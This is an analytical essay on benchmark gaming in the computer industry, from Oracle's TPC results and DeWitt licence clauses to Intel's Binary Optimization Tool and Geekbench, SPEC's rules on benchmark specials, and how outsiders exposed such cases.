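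Berenson was blunter in *Discrete Transactions and benchmark cheating* (2007), where he admitted that he had been "incensed" because DEC's engineers could not think of a real application for the feature. DEC therefore pushed hard for a rule against it, although DEC had published results that used the feature. The company sold both computers that ran Oracle and its own competing database, so it could gain either way.

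### The TPC's clause against benchmark specials

The TPC never ruled on whether discrete transactions were a benchmark special. It changed the rules instead. Vendors already had to test with software that anyone could buy, but nothing stopped them from building a special feature into that software. In September 1993 the council passed Clause 0.2, which took effect for TPC-A in June 1994. (It also began requiring independent auditors to approve results before publication.)

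The TPC-A specification of June 1994 prohibits "implementations that improve benchmark results but not real-world performance or pricing". The TPC welcomes a new technology if it is generally available, is relevant to the market the benchmark represents, and would plausibly be adopted by a significant number of users in that market. To avoid Berenson's problem of definition, the TPC gave its judges a list of questions and told them to weigh the answers together. The judges then decide whether the greater part of the evidence indicates a benchmark special.

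Most of the questions could have been written with Oracle in mind.

| Question in the clause, shortened | Evidence on discrete transactions |
|---|---|
| Is it available, documented and supported? | Yes, though Standish called it poorly documented |
| Do restrictions limit its use beyond TPC benchmarks? | Yes, many |
| Is it poorly integrated into the product? | It could make long reports fail |
| Does it exploit the limited nature of the benchmark? | TPC-A has one short transaction, which suits it well |
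| Does the vendor discourage its use? | No, Oracle's manual recommended it for some users |
| Does it require uncommon sophistication? | Yes, and the manual spoke of "sophisticated users" |
| Do customers in that market use it? | DEC's engineers could not think of an application |

Oracle chose not to test the feature against the new clause and withdrew all its results by October 1994. The withdrawal wasn't an admission, since the results had been valid when Oracle published them, but Oracle would have had difficulty arguing that the feature met the clause. It kept the feature in the product. Its 1997 manual, *Oracle8 Tuning*, gives the example of a library checking out a book, a short transaction that changes one record. By then Oracle had removed one of the limits on Levine's list, so a discrete transaction could lock a record and read its old value before changing it. The setting that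 enabled the feature became obsolete with the next version, Oracle8i, according to O'Reilly's *DISCRETE_TRANSACTIONS_ENABLED*. The library example shows that real uses were possible, but the feature probably didn't have many users, since Oracle dropped it so soon.

Clause 0.2 was less effective against a useful feature that happened to defeat a test. TPC-D, a later benchmark, was supposed to measure how well a database handles questions nobody has prepared for. Oracle ran it with materialized views, which store the results of a query for reuse. Companies that run the same sales report every morning save a lot of time this way, so materialized views are not a benchmark special. But the questions in TPC-D were known in advance. ITPro Today's *All's Fair?* judged that Oracle had kept to the letter of the benchmark and subverted its purpose. Microsoft responded to a public challenge from Oracle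 with OLAP Services, its own tool for preparing summaries in advance, which answered the fifth TPC-D question in 1.075 seconds on a system that cost about $600,000.

### Licences that forbid publishing results

Outsiders could rename a game or a phone app and publish the results, but publishing such a test of many commercial databases would break the licence agreement.

The restriction goes back to David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 1981 his group wanted to evaluate DIRECT, an experimental database system it had built, but DeWitt recalled in *The Wisconsin Benchmark* that no standard database benchmark existed. He wrote one with Dina Bitton and Carolyn Turbyfill, ran it on several databases and published the results. Oracle did very badly, and DeWitt told eWeek that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief, telephoned the chair of his department. *That time Oracle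 tried to have a professor fired for benchmarking* reports hearsay that Ellison tried to get DeWitt dismissed and that Oracle stopped hiring Wisconsin graduates for a time. Cube's *DeWitt Clause or Can You Benchmark a Database* adds that Michael Stonebraker, a co-creator of the rival database Ingres, also called to complain, though he and DeWitt remained friends.

Oracle then added a licence term, now called the DeWitt clause, that prohibited customers from publishing benchmark results, and many other vendors copied it. Microsoft's licence for SQL Server requires its written approval before anyone discloses benchmark results to a third party, according to Brent Ozar Unlimited's *The DeWitt Clause*. Researchers often get around such terms by publishing comparisons that don't name the databases.

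Vendors have a legitimate worry, because a database has hundreds of settings and a competitor can easily tune its own product carefully while leaving the other badly configured. But the clause blocks careful tests too. It also leaves vendors, who have the strongest reasons to flatter their products, as the main source of published figures.

Some companies have responded with reciprocal terms. The service terms of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, allow it to publish benchmarks of another company's products "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in that company's terms. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) compared this to copyleft, a type of software licence that requires people who build on shared code to share their changes.

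In November 2021, Databricks, a data-processing company, published a strong result on a TPC benchmark with 100 terabytes of data and a weaker one for its competitor Snowflake. It then replaced its own DeWitt clause with what it called a DeWitt Embrace Clause, under which anyone who publishes benchmark results for Databricks must let Databricks publish results for their products. In *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021), Databricks blamed the old clauses for the many benchmark comparisons that don't name the systems tested. Snowflake disputed the result and soon changed its terms too. According to Small Datum, Snowflake also explained how anyone could repeat its own test by signing up and spending about $300.

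These changes came from companies that expected to look good in a comparison. Many cloud vendors still restrict comparisons, according to *Transparency in benchmarking* by Ben Dicken of PlanetScale, a database company that used to have a DeWitt clause itself.

### Internet Explorer 9 and the loop that did nothing

Browser benchmarks are much easier to check, because anyone can download the test, read its code and change it. SunSpider, from the developers of the WebKit browser engine, measured how fast a browser ran small programs in JavaScript, the language of web pages. In November 2010 Rob Sayre, who worked on the competing browser Firefox at Mozilla, noticed that a test version of Microsoft's Internet Explorer 9 ran one SunSpider test, math-cordic, at least ten times faster than any other browser, according to SlashGear's *IE9 SunSpider Oddness Prompts Microsoft Benchmark-Gaming Rumors*.

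The test approximates sines and cosines. In outline, its main function looks like this:

```javascript
function cordicsincos() {
    var X, Y, CurrAngle;
    for (var Step = 0; Step < 12; Step++) {
        /* shift, add and subtract to refine X and Y */
    }
    /* the function ends without returning X or Y */
}
```

Sayre made two edited versions, one with an extra `true;` statement and the other with an extra `return;`. Neither edit changes what the function does, but Internet Explorer took 1 millisecond on the original and roughly 20 times as long on the edited versions.

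SunSpider adds up the times of its tests, so the shortcut took about 19 milliseconds off Internet Explorer's total. This small saving mattered because the leading browsers were by then only thousandths of a second apart.

Microsoft added a reply to its blog post *HTML5, and Real World Site Performance*. The browser had applied dead code elimination, a common technique that had already made early versions of Whetstone unreliable. The function in the math-cordic test calculates X and Y but never uses them, so the browser skipped the loop. Microsoft said this was neither a special case for the benchmark nor a bug. Its engine performed only a small set of these optimisations because analysing code takes time, which can make a page less responsive. Microsoft conceded that a rewritten test would bring its speed on math-cordic into line with other browsers. It also argued that the test was unrealistic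 because real pages use the fast sine and cosine functions that every browser provides.

This is a good explanation of why the loop vanished. It convinced at least one critic, who had been about to publish an attack on Microsoft and instead wrote OSnews' *Internet Explorer 9 Is Not Cheating on SunSpider Benchmark*. The explanation is weaker on why a stray `true;` brought the loop back. A new and cautious optimiser might give up whenever it meets a statement it has no rule for, and this one was evidently fragile.

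In a reply quoted by LiveSide, Sayre said the browser did not remove unused multiplications or divisions, which take longer than additions, and that the operations it could analyse "happen to be the ones that appear in the math-cordic benchmark". According to HEXUS, he accepted the method as valid but objected to how selectively Microsoft applied it. Glaeser's first sign that someone had built a compiler around eqntott was also an excellent result on the benchmark and a poor one on a near copy. The evidence suggests that Microsoft's engineers used math-cordic to decide what to optimise, but not that the browser recognised the test.

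The benchmark was at fault too. In July 2011 Maciej Stachowiak, a WebKit developer, reported that math-cordic's main function was dead code. His fix, *Changeset 90317* (2011), tried to stop browsers from deleting the calculation or working out the answer in advance.

### Why Google retired Octane

Google's case was different because the company wrote both the benchmark and one of the programs being measured. In 2012 it released Octane, a set of JavaScript tests that its engineers used to tune V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In April 2017 the V8 team announced in a post called *Retiring Octane* that it would stop maintaining the benchmark.

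The V8 team gave two main reasons for retiring Octane, its JavaScript benchmark. By about 2015 most browsers already had the optimisations that Octane rewarded, so higher scores did little to speed up real pages. Worse, some changes that raised the score made real pages slower.

One example was inlining, the merging of functions into the code that calls them, which had also raised Dhrystone scores. Inlining makes compilation take more time and memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inlining a function adds 5 milliseconds of compile time and saves 0.01 milliseconds per call. A benchmark that calls the function 100,000 times saves a second of running time, while a web page that calls it 20 times saves only 0.2 milliseconds, far less than the added compile time. Octane ran the same code over and over, whereas a loading page runs much of its code once or twice, so settings that suited Octane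 inlined too aggressively for the web.

V8 also tried to predict which data a program would keep for a long time, so that it could store it separately from short-lived data. This helps in general, but the rules the engineers derived from Octane slowed down Ember, a popular framework for building web applications. A special optimisation for the JavaScript operator `instanceof` helped a narrow set of cases in Octane but slowed down server programs.

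Engine developers even optimised for mistakes in the benchmark. One Octane test compared two objects with operators that make sense only for numbers or text. An engine that handled this comparison quickly could gain about 15% without users noticing any difference. Octane also appeared to penalise lazy parsing, in which a browser puts off reading code until a page needs it. Most real pages load faster that way because they contain a lot of code that never runs.

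Each change made some code faster, and the engineers presumably expected ordinary pages to benefit, so nobody was cheating. The account of the damage comes from the people who did the tuning, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it. The tuning sometimes made Chrome slower for its users, a worse result than with the matrix300 compilers, whose buyers merely gained nothing.

### Code that checks the maker's name

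Intel sells compilers and mathematical libraries as well as processors, and other companies use them to build software that also runs on competitors' chips. Such software often contains several versions of the same routine. The fastest may use SSE2, a set of instructions that process several numbers at once, and the slowest runs on any chip. When the program starts, it checks which instructions the processor supports and picks a version, a step that programmers call dispatch.

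Every processor also reports its maker, with a text such as "GenuineIntel" or "AuthenticAMD". A program can therefore choose in two ways:

```c
/* by capability */
if (has_sse2)
    fast_version();
else
    slow_version();

/* by maker */
if (maker_is("GenuineIntel") && has_sse2)
    fast_version();
else
    slow_version();
```

With the second method, an AMD processor that supports SSE2 runs the slow version. Agner Fog, a Danish programmer known for his manuals on writing fast code, complained for years that Intel's compilers and libraries did this, including publicly in *Intel's "cripple AMD" function* (2009). A program's developer might not know about it, and its buyers wouldn't either.

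This kind of dispatch is hard to expose with a renaming test because an ordinary user can't change the maker's name in a processor. The Nano, from the small chipmaker VIA, was an exception. In July 2008 the technology site Ars Technica ran Futuremark's PCMark 2005 on a Nano under its own name, then as an AMD chip, and then as an Intel chip. The memory score rose by about 10% with AMD's name and by 47.4% with Intel's.

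The hardware hadn't changed, so this is strong evidence that the program chose which code to run based on the chip maker's name. It doesn't prove that an Intel compiler was responsible, because the benchmark's own programmers could have written such a check. They may have done so innocently, since the Nano was newer than the benchmark and cautious programmers sometimes avoid special instructions on chips they haven't tested. Anyone who relied on the memory score would still have underestimated the chip by about a third (1 / 1.474 ≈ 0.68).

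AMD had included the compilers in its antitrust complaints against Intel. The companies settled in November 2009, when Intel paid $1.25 billion to end a much wider dispute and promised not to build anything into its products that artificially impaired AMD's. In December the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed its own complaint, alleging that Intel had redesigned its compilers and libraries around 2003 to make competing processors look slower, and had then promoted benchmark results without disclosing the effect.

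Intel denied breaking the law, and settled with the FTC in 2010 without admitting that it had. Its support staff had earlier told Fog that its dispatch was meant to give the best results on both Intel and AMD processors. There is also a reasonable technical argument for looking beyond a list of supported instructions. Two chips can support the same instructions but run them at very different speeds, so a version tuned for one may be slow on the other, and Intel could hardly be expected to tune its products for every competitor. That would justify leaving out fine adjustments for AMD's chips, but it doesn't explain sending them to the slowest version when they reported support for a faster one.

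The FTC's order required Intel to tell its compiler customers that its compilers might not optimise equally for other makers' processors, even with instructions those processors support. Intel had to set up a $10 million fund to reimburse software companies that wanted to rebuild their programs with a different compiler. It also had to warn in its advertising that software used in performance tests might have been optimised only for Intel processors.

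The order did not require Intel to choose code based on a processor's capabilities. A software company that read the notice could now pick another compiler or test its program on AMD machines. People who bought that company's program, or read a benchmark score produced with it, would not normally see the notice.

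## Where does optimisation end and cheating begin?

Vendors accused of gaming a benchmark have nearly always replied that they were optimising, and most could cite something true in their defence. Cache blocking speeds up matrix multiplication, for example, and the Galaxy S4's graphics chip could run at 532 megahertz. The two sides often agreed on the facts but not on what a score should mean. They used four tests to tell fair tuning from cheating.

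### Four tests and their weak points

In its 2003 audit, Futuremark accepted an optimisation if the graphics card did the same work and drew exactly the picture that the developer intended. Anyone with a reference image can check the picture without guessing at motives, which is a big advantage. But a routine written for a single program can also pass. In the forum discussion *iBOT thoughts*, an overclocker called Arni90 gave an extreme example involving SuperPI, an old benchmark that calculates digits of pi. If a vendor's software replaced SuperPI's code with that of a modern program that does the same job, a run might take three seconds instead of three minutes. Every digit would be correct, but you could infer very little from the score about how fast the computer runs other programs.

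Futuremark's demand for the same work might rule this out, but "the same work" is hard to define. SPEC's sealcrypto program executes fewer than half as many instructions when compiled with LLVM 22 as with GCC 14, but nobody thinks LLVM's developers cheated.

Graphics vendors preferred to judge an optimisation by whether it helps the program's users. ATI and Nvidia argued that because engineers routinely tune shaders for popular games, they could fairly do the same for 3DMark03, and Futuremark largely accepted this in its joint statement with Nvidia. Tuning a game is fair if the picture stays as good, because players get more frames. But people almost always use 3DMark03 to predict how fast games will run, and tuning it improves that prediction only for games that get the same attention from the vendor's engineers, which most games don't.

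Primate Labs, which makes Geekbench, asks whether scores from different machines remain comparable. A vendor can fail this standard without bad faith, wrong answers or skipped work, simply because its machine ran a different program from the others. The standard's weakness is that scores are never perfectly comparable. Geekbench relies on system software that differs between platforms, so processors already run different instructions for the same test, as PC Gamer's *Geekbench warns that Intel's BOT tool for the new Arrow Lake Plus* points out.

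SPEC's test is whether the method would also speed up programs that other people wrote for their own purposes. This is closest to what a buyer wants to know, but it is also the hardest to apply, because somebody has to find such programs and run them with and without the method.

### How Intel's tool changes a finished program

In March 2026 Intel introduced its Binary Optimization Tool (BOT or iBOT) with two new desktop processors, the Core Ultra 7 270K Plus and Core Ultra 5 250K Plus. Developers normally compile one version of a program for all x86 processors, the family that includes Intel's and AMD's PC chips. That version may suit an older chip or a competitor's chip better than a new Intel one. BOT works without the source code, replacing some of the program's instruction sequences with others that run faster on recent Intel chips.

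Robert Hallock and Mike Chynoweth of Intel explained the process to the Dutch site Tweakers, in an interview that Allcom's *Discussion* reproduces in English. Intel's engineers first run the program on a real processor and use counters built into the chip to find where it loses time. Chynoweth said this slows the program by less than 1%, whereas adding logging code slows it at least threefold and may distort the results. The engineers then work out replacements for those parts, and Intel ships them to users as a profile for that program.

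Hallock gave an example of a program that checks whether a value is below 10 and, if it is, runs an error handler. The handler's instructions come right after the check. Processors tend to fetch whatever comes next, so the cache fills with error-handling code that runs perhaps one time in a hundred or less. BOT can move the handler out of the way and put the normal code directly after the check. The program makes the same decisions and produces the same results, but the processor wastes less time.

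BOT is off by default. A user has to install Intel's software, tick a box for advanced mode and then turn the tool on. In March, Intel listed 12 games that BOT worked with and one other program, "Geekbench 6.3+ (Proof of Concept)".

Intel's tool did make games faster. In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Binary Optimization Tool tested and explained*, the reviewer ran ten of the games and found average gains of 8.3% on the cheaper chip and 7.5% on the more expensive one, where gains ranged from 0.5% in Tiny Tina's Wonderlands to 18% in Shadow of the Tomb Raider. Cyberpunk 2077 gained only 1.8% on the cheaper chip, and the reviewer suspected that Intel had included it because so many reviewers use it as a benchmark. Geekbench gained about 5% with one core and 3% with all cores.

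### Primate Labs flags the scores

Primate Labs objected almost at once. On 24 March, Poole (2026) reported in *Geekbench 6 and Intel's Binary Optimization Tool* that BOT raised overall Geekbench scores by up to 8% and some single workloads by up to 40%. Primate Labs said such results were not comparable with others because BOT changed the benchmark itself, and because Intel had not published how, so neither Primate Labs nor the public could judge whether other programs would gain as much.

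Primate Labs also had no way to tell whether the tool had been on during a given run, so it attached a warning to every Geekbench 6 result from a processor that supported BOT, including results from owners who had never turned it on. It warned readers that the result "may be invalid" because the system could run tools that modify programs.

About a week later, Primate Labs published its own tests on an MSI laptop with a Core Ultra 9 386H processor. Club386's *Geekbench is unhappy about Intel's Binary Optimisation due to potentially inflated scores* gives the figures.

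| Geekbench version | Cores used | BOT off | BOT on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | One | 2,955 | 3,119 | +5.5% |
| 6.3 | All | 16,786 | 17,705 | +5.5% |
| 6.7 | One | 2,938 | 2,937 | 0.0% |
| 6.7 | All | 16,892 | 17,045 | +0.9% |

Primate Labs says that scores from versions 6.3 and 6.7 are fully comparable, so the newer version served as a perturbation test, much as the renamed GLBenchmark had on the Galaxy S4. The gain almost disappeared in version 6.7. According to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench investigates up to 30% jump with Intel's iBOT*, BOT calculates a checksum of the program file to see whether it has a matching profile. Any update to a program changes its checksum, so the gain disappears unless Intel prepares a new profile.

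Several of Geekbench's workloads gained nothing in these tests, while object removal, a photo-editing task, ran 24.6% faster and the HDR workload, another photo task, ran 28.5% faster. Primate Labs counted the instructions in 100 runs of the HDR workload to find out why. The main difference was that BOT had replaced many scalar instructions, which handle one value at a time, with vector instructions, which handle several. In C the change would look roughly like this (an invented example in which the number of values is a multiple of eight):

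```c
/* scalar: one value per instruction */
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    out[i] = in[i] * gain;

/* vector: eight values per instruction */
for (i = 0; i < n; i += 8)
    store8(&out[i], mul8(load8(&in[i]), all8(gain)));
```

Scalar instructions fell from 220 billion to 84.6 billion, and vector instructions rose from 1.25 billion to 18.3 billion. These figures fit together very well. The 17 billion additional vector instructions, at eight values each, can do the work of about 136 billion scalar ones, and the number of scalar instructions fell by 135 billion. BOT apparently moved the arithmetic into vector instructions and left almost none of it out. (The total number of instructions fell by only 14%, so most of the workload's instructions must belong to neither group.)

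Intel's description of the tool also counted against the company. PC Gamer's *Geekbench says enabling Intel BOT paints an 'unrealistic picture' of CPU performance* quotes Primate Labs as saying that Intel's public documentation described only the reordering of code, a much simpler change than turning scalar code into vector code. Hallock's error-handler example is also about reordering. Intel may have had innocent reasons for describing the tool in simple terms, but outsiders had to find out for themselves what it did to the benchmark.

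BOT also added 40 seconds to Geekbench's first launch with the tool on and 2 seconds to later launches, and the score didn't include these delays. A full Geekbench run takes about five minutes, so a 5.5% speedup saves 16 seconds at most, and the first run would probably take longer with BOT than without it. Somebody playing a game for two hours would hardly notice the delay.

Geekbench 6.7, released in April 2026, can detect Intel's BOT, according to Tom's Hardware's *Geekbench 6.7 adds Intel BOT detection to spoof out 'unrealistic' CPU scores*. Primate Labs could now flag only the results from runs with BOT enabled, but it changed the label on those from "may be invalid" to "invalid". Older versions can't detect BOT, so TweakTown's *Intel's iBOT does more than code rearrangement* says that results from version 6.6 and earlier will remain flagged.

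### Intel's case

Intel had a better defence than most vendors in earlier disputes. It openly named Geekbench in its list. According to HotHardware's *Geekbench Warns Intel's New Optimization Tool Can Skew CPU Benchmark Results*, it also warned reviewers about the effect on Geekbench in the guide it sent with the chips, in a tone the site called "almost apologetic". Users could choose whether to turn the tool on, a choice Samsung and OnePlus had not given them with their clock boosts.

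Hallock told Tweakers that "we are not removing a single piece of work" that the program was supposed to do. He said Intel's engineers kept even calculations they could see were pointless, because they were in the original. Compilers are less strict and routinely delete useless work. Nobody in the dispute seems to have claimed that Geekbench gave wrong answers with BOT enabled, and the instruction counts support Hallock's claim for the arithmetic.

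He told Tom's Hardware that Geekbench was there to show what the tool could do for software other than games. Geekbench contains a test based on the Clang compiler, and he stressed that a profile for the real Clang might give a different result. The warning is fair, but in giving it he conceded Primate Labs' main point, because people read a Geekbench score as a prediction about real programs such as Clang.

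The Tweakers interviewers asked whether Intel would avoid optimising for Cinebench, a 3D rendering benchmark, because people might see it as cheating. Chynoweth answered that an optimisation "has to have a positive effect on the end user". He pointed to V-Ray, a rendering program used by film studios, whose developer had worked with Intel on similar optimisations and gained more than 15% on average. Hallock said Intel wanted to avoid "at all costs" the impression that it had enabled a feature and got a higher benchmark score. Geekbench, the only program on Intel's list that wasn't a game, doesn't fit this policy well because nobody outside benchmarking gains anything when it runs faster.

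Some reviewers partly sided with Intel. HotHardware thought the warning "a little unfair", because an owner of a supported chip has every reason to use BOT wherever it works, so the faster result is in a sense the chip's real performance. PC Gamer's *I've tested Intel's new Binary Optimization Tool* compared BOT to graphics drivers that replace shaders in particular games. A Tom's Hardware reader said that programmers normally vectorise photo-processing code, so Geekbench's version may be slower than the software people actually use. That may be true, but the remedy would be to change Geekbench for every processor, since AMD's chips also have vector instructions and BOT gives the faster code only to Intel's.

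Suppose a rival to the MSI laptop scores 3,050 on one core. The MSI scores 2,955 without BOT and 3,119 with it. With BOT, it would look 2% faster than the rival in the rankings, but it would be 3% slower in a typical program that BOT doesn't support. The rankings would be right only for programs that gain about as much from BOT as Geekbench does. PC Gamer suggested publishing results both with and without the tool, much as SPEC has long published base and peak results.

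HotHardware thought the verdict should depend on how many programs Intel went on to support. In June 2026 Intel's *Higher FPS, Smoother Gameplay* announced seven more games, for a total of 19. In Intel's own tests on the 270K Plus, the new games gained 12% on average, and Hollow Knight: Silksong gained 27%. These gains are larger than the ones Geekbench showed, so the Geekbench score doesn't exaggerate what BOT does for people who play those games. But 19 games are a tiny share of PC software, and Intel's engineers had to work on each one. Primate Labs was right that the score misleads everyone else, and given what it knew in March, it was reasonable to flag the results. Calling Intel's conduct cheating would go too far, because Intel disclosed both the tool and the Geekbench profile.

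In July Primate Labs released Geekbench 7, which has new workloads (Khullar, 2026, *Geekbench 7 introduces biggest overhaul yet*). Intel's profile for version 6.3 won't match the new version, so the question of whether such a profile is optimisation or cheating will come up again if Intel writes one for Geekbench 7.

### SPEC's definition of a benchmark special

The rules for SPEC CPU 2026 are the most detailed attempt to draw the line. SPEC accepts results only from methods that produce correct code for programs beyond its own benchmarks and that the vendor documents, supports and recommends for a wider class of programs. The correct-code requirement would rule out the faulty eqntott compilers. Rule 1.4.2 also prohibits benchmark specials, which SPEC defines as methods that are tuned to one of its benchmarks and don't reasonably apply to "independently written, real-world program code segments".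 A real-world program must be of production quality, widely used and useful for some practical task. A segment can be the whole program or any part of it.

The definition also covers magic numbers, the fixed values that a compiler uses to make decisions. For example, a compiler might merge a function into its caller only if the function has at most 40 instructions. Such limits are ordinary, but this one looks suspect if the developers picked 40 because an important function in a benchmark has exactly 40 instructions.

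SPEC supplies four tests for deciding whether a method is a special.

| Test | What it covers |
|---|---|
| A: proof of a special | The method responds to SPEC-specific information such as a name or path; or the compiler contains parts of a benchmark's code, input or output; or the method depends on information that could only have come from a SPEC benchmark before compilation |
| B: proof that it is not a special | The method takes effect in at least one independent real-world program, or part of one, and raises performance by more than 1.75% |
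| C: signs of a special | The method's conditions or technique are so specific that real programs would not reasonably benefit |
| D: signs that it is not | For example, it works across a common class of programs or on very different pieces of code, or a community compiler has adopted it |

SPEC calls A and B objective and C and D subjective. A method is a special if someone demonstrates A but not B, and it isn't if someone demonstrates B but not A. SPEC's committee turns to C and D when both A and B apply or neither does.

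To apply test B, a tester runs the independent program ten times with the method and ten times without it, then compares the medians so that one interrupted run can't decide the outcome. Suppose the median without the method is 100.0 seconds. If the median with it is 98.0 seconds, the program runs 2.04% faster and the method passes. If it is 98.5 seconds, the gain is 1.52% and the method fails. Measuring the reduction in running time instead (2.0% and 1.5%) gives the same results. Failing B alone doesn't make a method a special, because the committee can still weigh the other evidence.

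The bar is fairly low. A method that makes one SPEC program run twice as fast and a single outside program run 2% faster would pass B, and that would be enough unless someone also demonstrated A. SPEC's wording also seems to let the tester measure only part of a program, which may lower the bar further. If a method doubles the speed of a loop that takes up 1% of a program's running time, the loop gains 100% but the whole program gains only 0.5%.

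SPEC guards against invented evidence. Nobody may design or alter the outside program to resemble a SPEC benchmark, a code segment must run on data that arises from a real input to its program, and SPEC must be able to see the source code. Test A explicitly allows testers to try compiler settings on the benchmark until they find the fastest combination. This is also tuning to the benchmark, but any customer can use those settings.

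BOT would be hard to classify under SPEC's rules, which don't cover Geekbench. A checksum of a SPEC program would surely count as SPEC-specific information, so test A would apply. Test B depends on what counts as the method. No other program can gain from a profile made for one program, but many games gain well over 1.75% from a general technique such as moving rarely used code out of the way. SPEC defines a compiler method as a single optimisation with the checks it needs to work, which favours treating the general technique as the method. But Intel would have to show SPEC the source code of a game that benefits, and it doesn't have the source code of the commercial games it works on.

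SPEC allows tools that change a program while it runs, but only if the tester discloses them, uses them for the entire suite, and ensures that they don't affect later runs of the same benchmark. BOT's startup delay drops from 40 seconds to 2 after the first run, which suggests that it saves something for later runs. SPEC would probably refuse a result obtained that way, even if the committee decided that the optimisations themselves were not specials.

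### The tests applied to older cases

The four ways of drawing the line often lead to different conclusions about the same conduct. The table's last column applies the idea behind SPEC's rule, although two of the cases involve no SPEC program or predate the rule by decades.

| Case | Is the output as intended? | Do the program's own users gain? | Are scores still comparable? | Do independent programs gain? |
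|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache blocking in matrix300 | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, since only some vendors had the special compilers | Yes, if they multiply large matrices |
| Intel's compiler on xalancbmk | Apparently | Perhaps, if their data is similar | Doubtful | Few, according to SPEC |
| LLVM 22 on sealcrypto | Yes | Hardly, since the original library was already fast | Yes, if readers know the compiler | Some |
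| Clock boosting for phone benchmarks | Yes | No | No | No, because the phone denies them the boost |

Checking the output clears all four vendors, which makes it a poor test for anything except skipped or sloppy work.

Rule 1.4.2 would probably have allowed blocking in matrix300 too. Blocking speeds up plenty of scientific software by far more than 1.75%, so a vendor could easily have passed test B. A compiler that recognised only the exact loop in matrix300, or used block sizes that suited only 300 by 300 grids, might still have failed test A or C. But a general version would have raised the composite by nearly as much, and most buyers would still have gained nothing. The same is true of libquantum, where compilers could use a legitimate method to split the loop across cores. In these cases the problem was mostly the choice of program. To deal with this, SPEC reserves the right elsewhere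 in its 2026 rules to change or remove benchmarks.

The rule gives a clearer result for xalancbmk. SPEC found in 2024 that Intel's compiler relied on prior knowledge of the code and dataset, which matches the third part of test A almost word for word. Intel could still have contested the finding by showing that a widely used XML program gained more than 1.75% from the same transformation. Both tests would then have applied, and the committee would have had to decide how narrow the transformation was, which outsiders can't judge.

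Sealcrypto is a surprising case because the compiler change is innocent but may not easily pass test B. Programs that depend heavily on long multiplication have a reason to request the fast instruction directly, as Microsoft's encryption library does, which leaves the compiler nothing to improve. For the change to pass, somebody would have to find a widely used program that still writes the multiplication out step by step and gains enough from the change. If nobody did, and nobody demonstrated test A either, the decision would depend on C and D. The evidence there is good, because LLVM is a community compiler and the same multiplication occurs in stockfish, a program with a quite different purpose. The committee would almost certainly clear the change, but on its judgement, without a measurement.

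Clock boosting again makes it hard to decide what the method is. A phone that looks for a benchmark's package name plainly meets test A. But the phone's maker could reply that the method is a higher clock frequency, which speeds up nearly every demanding program by more than 1.75%. Even if the committee accepted that, the maker should still lose under test C, because a list of names that contains only benchmarks is about as specific as a condition can be.

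Samsung's Game Optimizing Service is harder to judge by SPEC's four tests, which all concern methods that make a benchmark faster. The service slowed down thousands of apps but not the benchmarks, so 3DMark ran at the phone's normal speed without any special method.

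## Which countermeasures worked?

SPEC's definition of a benchmark special helps only if someone looks for one. In most of the known cases an outsider looked first, often using only a renamed file. UL Solutions' *3DMark delisting of REDMAGIC 11 Pro phones* (2026) describes the newest case, which began in March 2026 when a YouTuber called Saityo drew attention to odd 3DMark results from the REDMAGIC 11 Pro, a gaming phone. UL obtained the phones and ran both the public version of 3DMark and a private, renamed copy. The public version scored up to 24% higher, and in April UL removed the phone and its sister model from its rankings.

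The table lists this case with eleven earlier ones. The delay is the time from the first affected product or score to the first public complaint.

| Case | Who noticed first | Method | Delay | What followed | Same firm again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, discrete transactions, 1992 | Tandem, a competitor | Analysis of Oracle's tests | 2 months | New TPC rule; Oracle withdrew its results | Accused over TPC-D |
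| Intel, eqntott, 1996 | Motorola, a competitor | Unknown | 4 months | Corrected scores | Yes, 2009 and 2024 |
| ATI, Quake III, 2001 | HardOCP, a review site | Renamed game | Weeks | Bad press; ATI removed the change | Yes, 2003 |
| Nvidia, 3DMark03, 2003 | ExtremeTech, a review site | Free camera, then edited shaders | About 3 months | Patched benchmark | Similar practice by 2009 |
| Intel, 3DMark Vantage, 2009 | AMD, a competitor | Renamed benchmark | Unclear | Bad press | Yes, 2024 |
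| Microsoft, SunSpider, 2010 | A Mozilla developer | Edited benchmark | Before release | Repaired benchmark | None known |
| Samsung, Galaxy S4, 2013 | A forum member | Clock readings, renamed test | About 3 months | Lawsuit, settled years later | Yes, 2013 and 2022 |
| OnePlus 3T, 2017 | XDA Developers | Disguised benchmark | Under 3 months | Promise to stop | Yes, 2017 and 2021 |
| Huawei, 2018 | AnandTech, a review site | Private copy of 3DMark | Unclear | Four models delisted | None known |
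| Samsung, Game Optimizing Service, 2022 | Korean users | Benchmark given a game's name | Up to 3 years | Four generations delisted | None known |
| Intel, xalancbmk, 2024 | SPEC | Internal audit | About 2 years | Over 2,600 results marked | Dispute over BOT, 2026 |
| REDMAGIC 11 Pro, 2026 | A YouTuber | Renamed copy of 3DMark | Months | Two models delisted | Too early to tell |

Competitors, reviewers or users were the first to expose the cheating in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is xalancbmk, which TechSpot's *Intel appears to have pulled a fast one on benchmark tests* traces to an internal audit at SPEC. Four of the outsiders worked for a direct competitor of the firm they exposed, which explains why they investigated but is also a reason to check their claims. Benchmark makers usually came second, but they were still important because they could modify their benchmarks in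 ways outsiders couldn't. Futuremark could edit its own shaders, and UL could compile a copy of 3DMark under another name.

Perturbation tests played a part in nine of the twelve cases. Renaming an app is easy, and vendors find the result very hard to explain away, as Samsung did with the Note 3.

The delays seem to depend on how easily an outsider can repeat the test. Anyone can download a browser benchmark, and Mozilla's developer caught Internet Explorer 9 before Microsoft released it. The xalancbmk optimisation was in a compiler and targeted part of a suite that takes hours to run, and it lasted about two years. The Game Optimizing Service doesn't fit this pattern, since renaming 3DMark would have exposed it on the first day. I suspect reviewers missed it because they were looking for phones that sped up benchmarks, not phones that slowed down everything else.

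Even a three-month delay is long for a product that sells best when new. The Galaxy S4 settlement covered only people who had bought the phone in its first few months on sale.

Four of the nine firms in the table clearly cheated again, although ATI's second offence was mild. The later case usually took a different form. Samsung, for example, dropped its benchmark list with Android 4.4, and its next scandal involved a list of apps to slow down. This suggests that exposure ends a particular trick but does little about the incentive to cheat. The repeat offences don't show that these four firms are worse than the others, because they release many products and reviewers examine them closely.

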